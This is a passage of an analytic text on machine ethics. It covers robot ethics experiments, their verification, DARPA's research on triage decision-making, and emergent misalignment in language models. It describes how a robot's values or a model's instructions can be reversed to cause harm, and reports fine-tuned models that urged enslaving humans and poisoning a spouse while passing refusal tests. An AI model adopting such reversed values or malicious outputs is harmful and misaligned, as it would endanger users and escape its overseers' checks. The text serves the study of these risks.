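The robot's specification covered which outcomes were worse but not what to do about a tie. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is a respectable reason, but the omission led to both proxies falling into the hole in 14 runs. A coin toss would have been fair to both and would probably have saved one of them in most of those runs, since A never failed when it had only one proxy to rescue.

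The experimental setup also made the robot's task easier. An overhead camera system tracked all the robots in place of A's own sensors, and a laptop ran the simulation. The program already contained the hole's position, and because A did not use its sensors to find holes, it would have driven into a new one. The rescues also relied on H swerving when something blocked its way, whereas a person might walk round the robot and still fall in.

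### What a proof about the rule covers

Trials can show that the robot usually does well, but not that its rule always selects the best action available. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used model checking to try to prove that it does. This method needs a finite number of states, which a real arena does not have, so they rewrote the consequence engine and replaced the arena with a 5 by 5 grid that had a hole in the middle. In each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

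They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because sometimes a person did. But they proved something narrower about each person:

If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in.

A "belief" here is only an entry in the program's memory. The guarantee also did not keep everyone safe. When Dennis and colleagues ran their model through a program that calculates probabilities, they found that the first person never fell into the hole, but the second had about a 72% chance of falling in. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its goal. When the second person then walked towards the hole, the hole lay between her and the robot. The robot had no safe path to her, so the proved statement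 did not apply.

The robot had followed its rule perfectly, but its first move had put her out of reach. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless-looking move will leave it with only bad ones. The 72% comes from a very crude grid and should not be taken as an estimate of how often the laboratory robot would fail.

Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine without an arena. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action therefore had 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, which made 16⁴ = 65,536 cases for the four actions together. In every case, the engine selected an action predicted to end with the person in the hole only if all the other actions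 were predicted to end that way too.

For this component, such a proof is better evidence than any number of successful trials, because it covers every case. But it applies only to the choice the engine makes after the sensors have located everyone and the simulator has predicted what will happen next. If the cameras lose track of the person, or if she speeds up when the simulator predicted she would stop, the engine will still choose correctly among the predicted outcomes, but those predictions will be wrong. Dennis and colleagues accept that a system of this kind can be no better than its simulator. Their proof also applies only to their rewritten program, not to the one that ran on the e-pucks, which chose actions by adding weighted scores.

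The proof also takes the order of priorities as given. In the version that Dennis and colleagues checked, the robot would fall into the hole rather than let a person collide with something. Most designers would probably want an exception for minor bumps, but the language they devised could not express one. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes a different check, an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This tests the priorities, but only in the dilemmas that somebody thinks of.

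A proof also covers only the program that someone checked. Anyone who edits the program afterwards leaves the proof behind.

### Changing one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, based their experiment on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. They imagined a robot assistant called Walter, which has X-ray vision and points out the right cup. In the laboratory, they used two 60 cm tall humanoid Nao robots and two positions on the floor that served as buttons. One robot stood in for the person and walked towards one of the buttons. The other was the assistant, and only it had information about which button was correct.

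About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It worked out which button the person was heading for from her direction of movement, and assumed that she would follow if it pointed. For each action it predicted where she and it would end up. It then calculated how good each final position was:

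q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. If the buttons are 2 metres apart, someone who ends up at the wrong button has d = 0 and scores about 0.08, while someone at the correct one has d = 2 and scores almost exactly 1. The assistant calculated this score for both the person and itself. One line of code then determined which score counted, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed only that line.

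| Robot | Score it maximises | If she heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and she switches |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes there itself and blocks her | Goes to the correct button itself and ignores her |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing, and she loses |

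Reversing the sign of the helpful robot's scores is enough to make it aggressive. When the person is heading for the correct button, she gets a score of 1 if the robot does nothing and 0.08 if it points to the wrong button. The helpful robot chooses the higher score, so it leaves her alone. With the sign reversed, the scores are −1 and −0.08, so the robot gets the higher score by pointing to the wrong button. Samuel's example of give-away checkers depends on the same kind of reversal.

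Everything else in the program stayed the same. To help someone, the robot has to predict where she is going, what would be good for her, and how she will react, and it would need the same abilities to harm her. Vanderelst and Winfield therefore call their result "hardly surprising". They published traces of three runs for each robot and each choice of button, which is far too few to estimate a failure rate but enough to show that such a reversal is possible.

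The experiment does not show that an outsider could reverse the robot's rule. Vanderelst and Winfield had written the program and knew which line to change, while an outsider would have to get past whatever locks the manufacturer had fitted. The aggressive robot also succeeded because the experimenters had programmed the "person" to trust it. A real player would probably stop following its advice after losing a few times, though a robot with a gun could harm someone who didn't trust it.

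Winfield became more pessimistic about building ethical robots. In *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016), he still thought their benefits far outweighed the risks, provided engineers made it impossible to hack a robot's ethics. The first version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) also advocated building them, with laws to prevent misuse. The 2018 version reports the same three experiments but concludes that the risks raise "serious doubts" about giving explicit ethics to safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield confirms that he had changed his mind. Since the experiments had not changed, his new view must rest on a different judgement about how likely people are to tamper with robots.

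One reason he and Vanderelst give is that an explicitly ethical robot concentrates its behaviour in a few rules, which makes it an easier target. The same concentration allowed Dennis and colleagues to check 65,536 cases. When a value sits in one small, readable place, its designers can set it, prove things about it and correct it, and anyone else who gains access can reset it just as quickly. Designers could scatter the value through the whole program to make tampering harder, but they would then have trouble checking it themselves. (A trained language model has no such line to edit, but further training can still change its values.)

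### When a weapon changes hands

A military robot will probably meet someone who wants to reverse its rules, though a care robot in a hospital may never do so. An enemy who captures a military robot has plenty of time to study it, and may not need to reverse a rule at all. The consequence engine of Dennis and colleagues contains a list of whom to protect first, and a captor could put his own soldiers at the top without changing the rest of the program. The robot would then work as reliably as before, but it would protect the captor's soldiers first.

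A buyer of second-hand weapons can reprogram them more easily than a captor can, since the sale may include the manuals and passwords. On the tool view, the machine should now serve its new owner's purposes. He does not have to keep the first owner's promise that it would spare civilians unless the contract or the law requires him to. Even the first buyer may not know which values the machine has. Vanderelst and Winfield warn that a manufacturer could secretly add unethical behaviour for commercial gain, citing the Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015 as a precedent.

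Vanderelst and Winfield suggest encrypting a robot's ethical rules, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server before using them, but they don't expect either measure to stop determined hackers who are willing to steal the keys. A support engineer who is entitled to adjust the settings may not need to steal anything, and can choose bad settings deliberately or by mistake. For this reason, Vanderelst and Winfield would prefer robots to have no adjustable ethics. But Arkin's two-key rule exists because armies want to be able to change a robot's ethical settings.

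The server raises another problem for weapons, because someone has to decide what the robot does when it can't connect. In the 2016 version of the paper, the robot shuts down. In the 2018 version, it keeps running without its explicit ethics. That may be reasonable for a care robot, which would become an ordinary machine with ordinary safety features. It would be dangerous for a weapon, because an enemy or an impatient officer could remove the rules by blocking a radio signal. Shutting down is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon by blocking the same signal.

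The most likely people to change a weapon's values are the ones who own it, and they may do so gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can shield a civilian from gunfire or stay behind a wall. Shielding her scores 1.0 for her and 0.3 for the robot, and staying back scores 0.4 for her and 1.0 for the robot. Its designers have it maximise:

civilian's score + w × robot's score

They set w to 0, so the robot shields her. After losing several expensive robots, the army raises w to 0.5. Shielding her now scores 1.15 and staying back scores 0.9, so the robot still shields her. The army loses a few more robots and raises w to 1. Staying back then scores 1.4 and shielding her scores 1.3, so the robot stays back. Nobody has reversed a sign or decided to abandon civilians, and each change might look like routine maintenance in the records. Vanderelst and Winfield's competitive robot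 is the extreme case, in which only the robot's own score counts.

Checks on an army's instructions to its robots may not catch this kind of reversal. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, a US military project, aims to use logic to check that mission orders approved by humans are precise, unambiguous and free of contradictions. Such a check could stop a muddled order, but it would pass a clear and consistent order to accept more civilian deaths.

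Winfield's advice to leave explicit ethics out is also weaker for weapons than for cars. A driverless car can stop for anything in its way without ethical rules. But an autonomous weapon is built to find and shoot people, and leaving the rules out would have the same effect as an enemy removing them.

### Building the ethics into the operating system

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) raise a similar worry in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*. They imagine that NATO fits every military robot with excellent ethical controls, but as a separate program that runs on top of the operating system. Terrorists steal one of the robots, delete that program and keep the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare this with the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable by following instructions from the internet, without damaging the car. They expect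 people to want to remove a military robot's ethical controls far more than drivers want to speed.

They propose that every robot's operating system should contain an "ethical substrate", a layer between the sensors and motors and all the higher-level programs. No action could reach the motors without this layer's approval. Ideally, every change to the robot's software would also need its approval.

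Their worked example is about an accident, not a theft. A hospital robot receives a new "empathy" module, which obliges it to take care of a patient's needs. The patient needs money, and the robot can get it only by selling drugs, which is illegal. In the logic they use, an obligation to do one act is also an obligation to do any other act it requires. The robot is therefore obliged to sell drugs, even though its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes when the software checks it separately, but a theorem prover finds the contradiction when it is given all the statements together.

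This is an advantage because people will add modules to robots without thinking through how they combine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that the substrate could reject the new module or make the smallest set of changes that removes the contradiction. The second option is risky, since deleting the ban on illegal acts is as small a change as deleting the duty of care. The designers would have to specify which rules the repair may not change.

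The substrate would protect best against theft when the thief can only add or remove programs. A militia that steals one robot may not have anyone who can rebuild an operating system, and if the robot will not move without its substrate, such a militia could not use it. A state with good engineers could replace the whole operating system, or take out the computer and connect its own to the motors and the gun. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, a later paper that uses the same idea, assumes that nobody could remove or modify the robot's substrate, but does not explain how an engineer would achieve this.

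Like Arkin's governor, the substrate would offer little protection against an adversary who deceives the sensors instead of tampering with the substrate itself. It also would not restrain the people authorized to update it. If nobody had that authority, the original values would stay in force, including any mistakes in them. For example, nobody could have tightened Patriot's criteria after the Tornado shootdown if the system had been impossible to change.

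Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that they were far from building this. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of military or hospital robots, so their ethical software ran at the higher level they consider unsafe. They also wanted formal proofs that the substrate works, but said that very few people have the training to produce them.

### Two readings of the reversal

A defender of the tool view can cite these experiments as support. Winfield's team set out to build a robot that puts a person's safety before its own, and succeeded in a small arena. The helpful, competitive and aggressive assistants all behaved as their programmers had chosen and showed no sign of a will of their own. Vanderelst and Winfield call robots "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools", and hold people responsible for how robots behave.

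A critic can accept all of this and reply that the robot obeyed whoever had last edited its rule. It was an extension of its designers until other people altered it, and then it became an extension of them, with no means of preferring its designers. The experiments support the claim that designers can choose a machine's values, at least for simple tasks, but they undermine the claim that the choice will last. On this evidence, whether a machine keeps a value depends much less on how good the value is than on who can change it.

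Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots and that governments will have to regulate them. Standards and the threat of scandal may well influence a manufacturer that wants to stay in business, but are unlikely to influence a militia with a stolen robot. An army that changes its own weapons may also be responsible for investigating the change.

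## DARPA's In the Moment programme: matching a machine to a chosen decision-maker

Nobody disputed that Winfield's robot should keep a person out of a hole, but experienced medics often disagree about whom to treat first. A machine that decides for them must therefore follow somebody's priorities. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a programme called In the Moment to give machines the priorities of chosen experts. The programme is an unusually direct test of the view that robots are tools. Researchers pick a person, measure how that person decides which casualties to treat first when there is not enough help for everyone (triage), and try to make a machine decide the same way.

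DARPA wants machines that can make difficult decisions alone, and its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), excludes any approach that needs human help with them. One example in the call is a combat hospital led by a senior trauma surgeon. Before using the machine, she would answer a series of questions, and the software would adjust until it decided as she would. DARPA expects that she would then be responsible for the machine's decisions, as she is for every other decision made in her hospital.

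### Why the programme starts from disagreement

Engineers usually check software against answers that people agree on, such as which photographs show a cat. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), the programme's manager, Matt Turek, explained that this does not work where trusted experts disagree about the right answer. He also did not want designers to fix the priorities in advance. The makers of a driverless car can decide once how much risk it should take, because the rules of the road hardly change, but a commander's priorities change from one operation to the next.

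DARPA borrowed its solution from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw different outlines around the same organ on a scan, so researchers count a program as comparable to a human if its outline falls within the range that experts draw. In the same way, DARPA planned to put difficult triage choices to perhaps three to five trusted experts and see whether a machine's choices fell within the range of theirs.

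Radiologists outlining an organ disagree because they cannot see its edge clearly, but the edge is real. Two medics who disagree about whether to treat their own unit first may both see the casualties clearly. If one always puts the unit first and the other never does, a machine that does so half the time is in the middle of their range but decides like neither of them. DARPA partly anticipated this problem by asking bidders how their scores would handle experts who form separate groups. It also told them to match the largest group of similar experts in the first phase and a single expert in the second. But in a pool of five experts, the largest group might be two people.

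### Measuring a medic

The programme describes a medic by "decision-maker attributes", which are tendencies that affect her choices. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used six of these attributes and 62 written scenarios.

| Attribute | What a medic with a high score does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
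| Fairness | Ignores patients' identity, group and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a narrower range of possible outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or were not to blame | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

The researcher who wrote each scenario labelled the possible answers as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. Hu and colleagues intended the labels to be obvious, but some are not. In one scenario, a medic at a field hospital has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. The medic and assistant can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival. Or the medic can treat three, who will have a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, who will have a low chance of saving them. Hu and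 colleagues label the second plan as risk-averse.

If the moderate chance is 50%, the high one 90% and the low one 10%, both plans save three people on average. The number of survivors varies less under the second plan (a standard deviation of about 0.7 instead of 1.2), so the label is accurate for the total. But a medic who hates the risk of abandoning anyone would choose the first plan, and the researchers would record her as a risk-taker.

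In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Cohn, Bixler and colleagues combined such questions with standard psychological tests to measure real people. They recorded how each medic's answers varied, as well as the average, because nobody decides the same way every time. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, but they asked fewer and used a statistical method to turn the answers into a smooth curve.

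Smoothing cannot make up for having few answers. If a medic chooses to save the larger group in 6 out of 8 questions, the 95% confidence interval for her true tendency to do so is about 35% to 97%. If she did so in 30 out of 40, the interval would be about 59% to 87%.

To score a match, Cohn and colleagues compare the medic's spread of answers, P, with the machine's, Q, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

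M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The divergence is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the medic favours the larger group 80% of the time and the machine does so 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.07.

A score based only on these spreads can miss disagreements over individual cases. If the medic and the machine each favour the larger group half the time, they match perfectly on this score, even if the machine does so in exactly the cases where she does not. DARPA's definition is stricter because it requires the machine to show the same attributes in the same contexts.

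### One ambulance and two patients

In another of Hu and colleagues' scenarios, a medic in a rural area is loading a patient into an ambulance after a shooting at a shop. The ambulance has room for one patient, and her partner tells her that a second, inside the shop, is in equally serious condition. The police say the patient she is loading is an armed robber and the other is the clerk he shot.

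Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how the software the company built for the programme makes such choices. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes the method in more detail and represents the target as a set of numbers between 0 and 1.

In an example with invented numbers, medic A scores 0.8 for continuing care and 0.3 for moral desert, while medic B scores 0.3 and 0.8. The distance between a medic and an option is the sum of the differences between the medic's scores and the option's ratings.

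| Option | Continuing care | Moral desert | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the robber | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Take the clerk | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |

Given the same facts and ratings, a machine matched to medic A takes the robber, and one matched to medic B takes the clerk. An advantage of this design is that anyone can read the target, and changing it does not require retraining the language model.

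The language model's ratings matter more for a medic with less definite views, because they can decide who gets the ambulance. If she scores 0.5 on both attributes, the robber's distance is 0.8 and the clerk's is 0.7, so the machine takes the clerk. If the language model had rated taking the clerk 0.0 instead of 0.2 for continuing care, the clerk's distance would be 0.9 and the machine would take the robber.

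Steering can also override medical need. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a choice between first treating a thief or a less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. The unsteered software treated the thief first. When the researchers set it to high moral desert, it treated the other person first because he had more "moral merit".

### How well language models follow an attribute

Hu and colleagues used a simpler method on four openly available language models from 2023. They wrote instructions that defined an attribute and told the model to decide as someone with a high or low level of it would. For low fairness, they told the model that its reasoning "should reflect your prejudices".

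Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Hu and colleagues also tried a vote. They asked the model each question five times with the instructions for the target and five times with the opposite instructions. An option gained a point each time the model chose it under the target instructions and lost one each time under the opposite ones. Suppose the target is high continuing care, and the model chooses the robber three times out of five under the target instructions and once out of five under the opposite ones. The robber scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the clerk scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the robber wins.

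The table gives the average percentage of answers that matched the labels, first for high targets and then for low ones.

| Model | No target | Instructions only | Instructions and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

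The best model followed the target about five times out of six, and Falcon hardly responded. These are good results for a method that needs no training, but some are based on very few questions. Three configurations got a perfect score for high protocol focus, which had only three scenarios. The targets were also the researchers' own labels rather than real medics' answers.

The vote helped only because it included the opposite instructions. Asking Llama 2 13B five times with the target instructions alone left its scores at about 80% and 76%. So the method works best with a model that can also act on the opposite value. Anyone who swapped the two sets of instructions would turn a fair machine into an unfair one. Vanderelst and Winfield had to change a line of code to reverse their robot's behaviour in this way, but here changing a paragraph of English would be enough. Hu and colleagues acknowledge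 that malicious people could use similar methods.

### Whether medics hand over the decision

DARPA's main test is whether triage professionals would rather delegate to a matched machine than to a baseline version with no information about human attributes. DARPA wanted them to prefer the matched machine 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second.

The programme's evaluation team reports that it reached the higher figure. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, gives results for 64 military medical staff recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. The team measured each person on four attributes: how much they favoured blameless patients, favoured their own unit, protected themselves, and searched for new casualties instead of staying with current ones. Participants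 then saw decisions by matched, baseline and mismatched machines. When they had to choose between a matched and a baseline machine, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

The link with trust was much weaker. The correlation between how closely a machine matched a participant and how much the participant trusted it was 0.22 or 0.23, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA had aimed for 0.3 and then 0.5 on a related statistic.

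The two results are compatible, because a forced choice can show a preference without showing how strong it is. A medic who rates her trust in one machine at 2 out of 7 and in another at 1 out of 7 will pick the first every time, but she may not want either of them making decisions about patients. So the 85% does not show that medics would hand over the decision if they could keep it.

People may also trust a machine merely because it agrees with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians. When the machine made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating rose by a factor of 1.87, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the machine. The participants had no medical or triage training to help them tell good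 triage from bad, so their trust is poor evidence that the machine's decisions were good.

British researchers ran similar trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 report by the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes the method but gives no results. Participants decided whether to delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this prevents a dislike of machines from affecting their decisions, but medics who know they are dealing with a machine might decide differently.

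### Copying a medic's faults

A machine can match a medic perfectly and still have bad values. The First Geneva Convention says that only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A machine matched to a medic who puts her own unit ahead of more badly wounded strangers would consistently break this rule. The British trial asked about unit loyalty only where the injuries were comparable, so loyalty could serve as a tie-breaker there. But the distance formula would not limit loyalty to ties unless the designers added a separate rule, like one of Arkin's prohibitions.

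DARPA can reply that the military already trusts the programme's experts to make these decisions, and that a team advises the programme on legal, moral and ethical questions. This is a fair answer if the alternative to the machine is the same medic making the same choices. But one of DARPA's examples is a machine modelled on a small group of experts and used across the entire force, so a bias that would otherwise affect one hospital would affect all of them.

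*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* raises further worries about DARPA's plans, including biased data, situations unlike any in the data, and uncertainty about who is to blame when a patient dies. It adds that many bereaved people want to know that the person responsible feels regret or did their best. They could at least hold DARPA's hospital leader responsible. She can regret relying on the machine, but she may never have thought about their relative.

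### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

In the Moment judges a machine by whether it agrees with a person. Another DARPA programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), seeks a more general standard. DARPA (2024) says ASIMOV aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. ASIMOV does not build weapons or the software that controls them. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the intended scale to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale from the 1970s.

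Seven organisations won contracts, including Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, whose academics are working with colleagues at Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). The teams are building software that generates many versions of a scenario, each more ethically difficult than the last. A drone might face an enemy convoy on an empty road, then the same convoy next to a parked taxi, then one next to a hospital. If the drone did well only on the empty road, a commander would know where not to use it.

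Both announcements describe plans, not results, though DARPA says the work will be public. T. J. Klausutis, who manages ASIMOV, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Somebody also has to decide what counts as difficult and what counts as doing well. DARPA makes following the commander's intent a key part of ASIMOV, so Matthias's objection to Arkin's governor also applies. If the benchmark gives obedience too much weight, a weapon could score well by carrying out a bad order.

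The New Republic asked whether anyone can teach ethics to a technology that cannot doubt. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at RTX, one of the contractors, replied that a machine could start by recognising that it could have done something else. She thinks of doubt as something like probability, but says the computation quickly becomes enormous. A probability could be enough to make a machine refer a hard case to a human, but In the Moment's machines are supposed to work without human involvement.

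### New situations and false information

DARPA required machines to handle scenarios and experts that their developers had not seen. This is a better test than repeating known answers, but the new scenarios are still about triage, and most of the questions offer a fixed set of choices. McVay and colleagues found that people's answers to written questions predicted what they did in a virtual-reality emergency, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This is good evidence that the attributes describe something stable in people, but it does not show that a machine with the same four scores would act as they did. Medics also have values that nobody measured, so two medics with identical scores might disagree about whether to treat a child before a soldier.

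This matters less if the machine does only the job researchers tested it on. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that trusting a machine with any problem it might be given would require a nearly perfect match in values and complete trust in its knowledge. The triage studies fall far short of that standard and support, at most, delegating choices much like the ones in the tests.

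The larger gap is in what the machine knows. DARPA excluded research on sensing and perception, and researchers give the machines the facts in a form that software can read. This was a sensible way to keep vision errors from distorting a study of decisions, and DARPA planned separate experiments with incomplete information. But in the ambulance case, the outcome depends on what the police said. If they confused the two patients, a machine matched to medic B would save the robber and leave the clerk behind, even though its values were working as intended.

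People would also have a reason to lie to such a machine. A wounded attacker could claim to be a victim, or put on a dead soldier's jacket to benefit from a preference for the medic's own unit. He would gain less from either trick if the machine based its decisions only on medical need.

The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, may be a harder test. Kitware is extending its method to cyber defence, where a machine has to weigh keeping data secret and accurate against keeping a system running. Unlike most triage, this work always involves an opponent. An attacker who knew that the machine put secrecy first could fake a data leak to make it shut the system down.

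## Language models: values set by training, and how they shift

In the triage research, Hu and colleagues rewrote a paragraph of a language model's instructions, and this changed which patient it would treat first. But a language model has tendencies from its training before anyone instructs it. These aren't written in its code, so its designers have to infer them from what the model does.

### How training gives a model its values

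Training begins by having the model predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the correct word. The text includes medical textbooks, court reports and the speeches of villains in novels. A model that predicts all of it well has learned to imitate all of it, so at this stage it will continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's advice.

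Developers then train the model to answer as they want it to. Researchers call this alignment, and Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe it as typically having two stages. The model first learns from examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and many developers train a separate program to predict those choices. It gives each answer a reward r, set so that this formula fits the raters' choices as closely as possible:

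P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A's reward is 2 points higher than answer B's, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the model's weights so that it produces answers with high rewards. This lets people pass on a standard they cannot define, which is what Wiener wanted from his human critic of machine translations. But raters can only reward what they notice, and they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

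Some developers also train models on written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends its language model, Claude, to have. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document to generate training examples and rank responses. The document mostly relies on principles that call for judgement instead of rigid rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Claude writes some of the training data using the document, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

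Anthropic's constitution is a specification in ordinary English, so it is far easier to write than Arkin's formulas and can cover far more. But the ethical governor checks each proposed attack against Arkin's formulas, and an engineer can find the formula that blocked an attack. The constitution affects Claude only through training. It shapes the examples and rankings, which shape the weights, and nobody can find its sentence about biological weapons by inspecting those weights.

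Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals, and they promise to report where it doesn't. This is sensible, though Anthropic can only report the differences it finds.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered by accident how much a little extra training can change a model's values. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The flaws were unlabeled, and the examples contained no mention of harming anyone.

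The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband poison him. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

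Betley and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on insecure code had simply worn away the model's safety training. They compared the model with others that they had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Those models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model, which still refused to provide a recipe for napalm.

Rao and colleagues note that training on matched control data also did not produce the effect. In one control, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. So the flaws in the code were not enough on their own to change the model. It seems to have mattered that the answers looked like the work of someone willing to harm an unsuspecting user.

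These results suggest that a model's values are hard to verify. A tester who checked only whether the model refused dangerous requests might have passed it. Rao and colleagues gave their own misaligned models a standard test of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment.

As with Patriot, a short series of tests can miss a rare failure. If the model gave malicious answers 1 time in 1,000, a tester who asked 44 questions would see none about 96% of the time.

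### Bad advice, rewards and other models

Many kinds of training data besides insecure code can cause models to give malicious answers. Quanta Magazine also reported that researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and that these models gave malicious answers as much as 40% of the time.

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from car maintenance to law. For each question, they wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models fine-tuned on wrong answers in any of the fields became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because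 a person checking the data is less likely to catch them.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result without giving the models any bad answers to copy. They let the models write their own answers and rewarded the wrong ones. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, but several of these models still became misaligned. Since the training included no example answers that could hint at malice, the malice must have come from something the models had already learned.

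Later studies differ on how common the effect is. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports it in every model and subject tested, with 17% to 35% of answers misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download and found it consistently in only two, both very large. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models showed a clear effect.

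Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the data, the models and the definition of a bad answer. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to make results comparable by testing 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets for eight separate kinds of misbehaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often misbehaved in very different ways. Two models might both give misaligned answers 10% of the time, for example, but one gives dangerous medical advice while the other lies to its users, a difference that would matter to an army choosing between them.

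Fine-tuning a model on flawed data sometimes makes it malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment, but it is hard to predict when this will happen.

### Why bad code might lead to malice

In the leading explanation, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, or personas, including villains, from the text used in its first stage of training. When developers fine-tune the model on bad answers, they strengthen the personas likely to give such answers. Those personas also behave badly in other ways, so the model's behaviour gets worse more generally.

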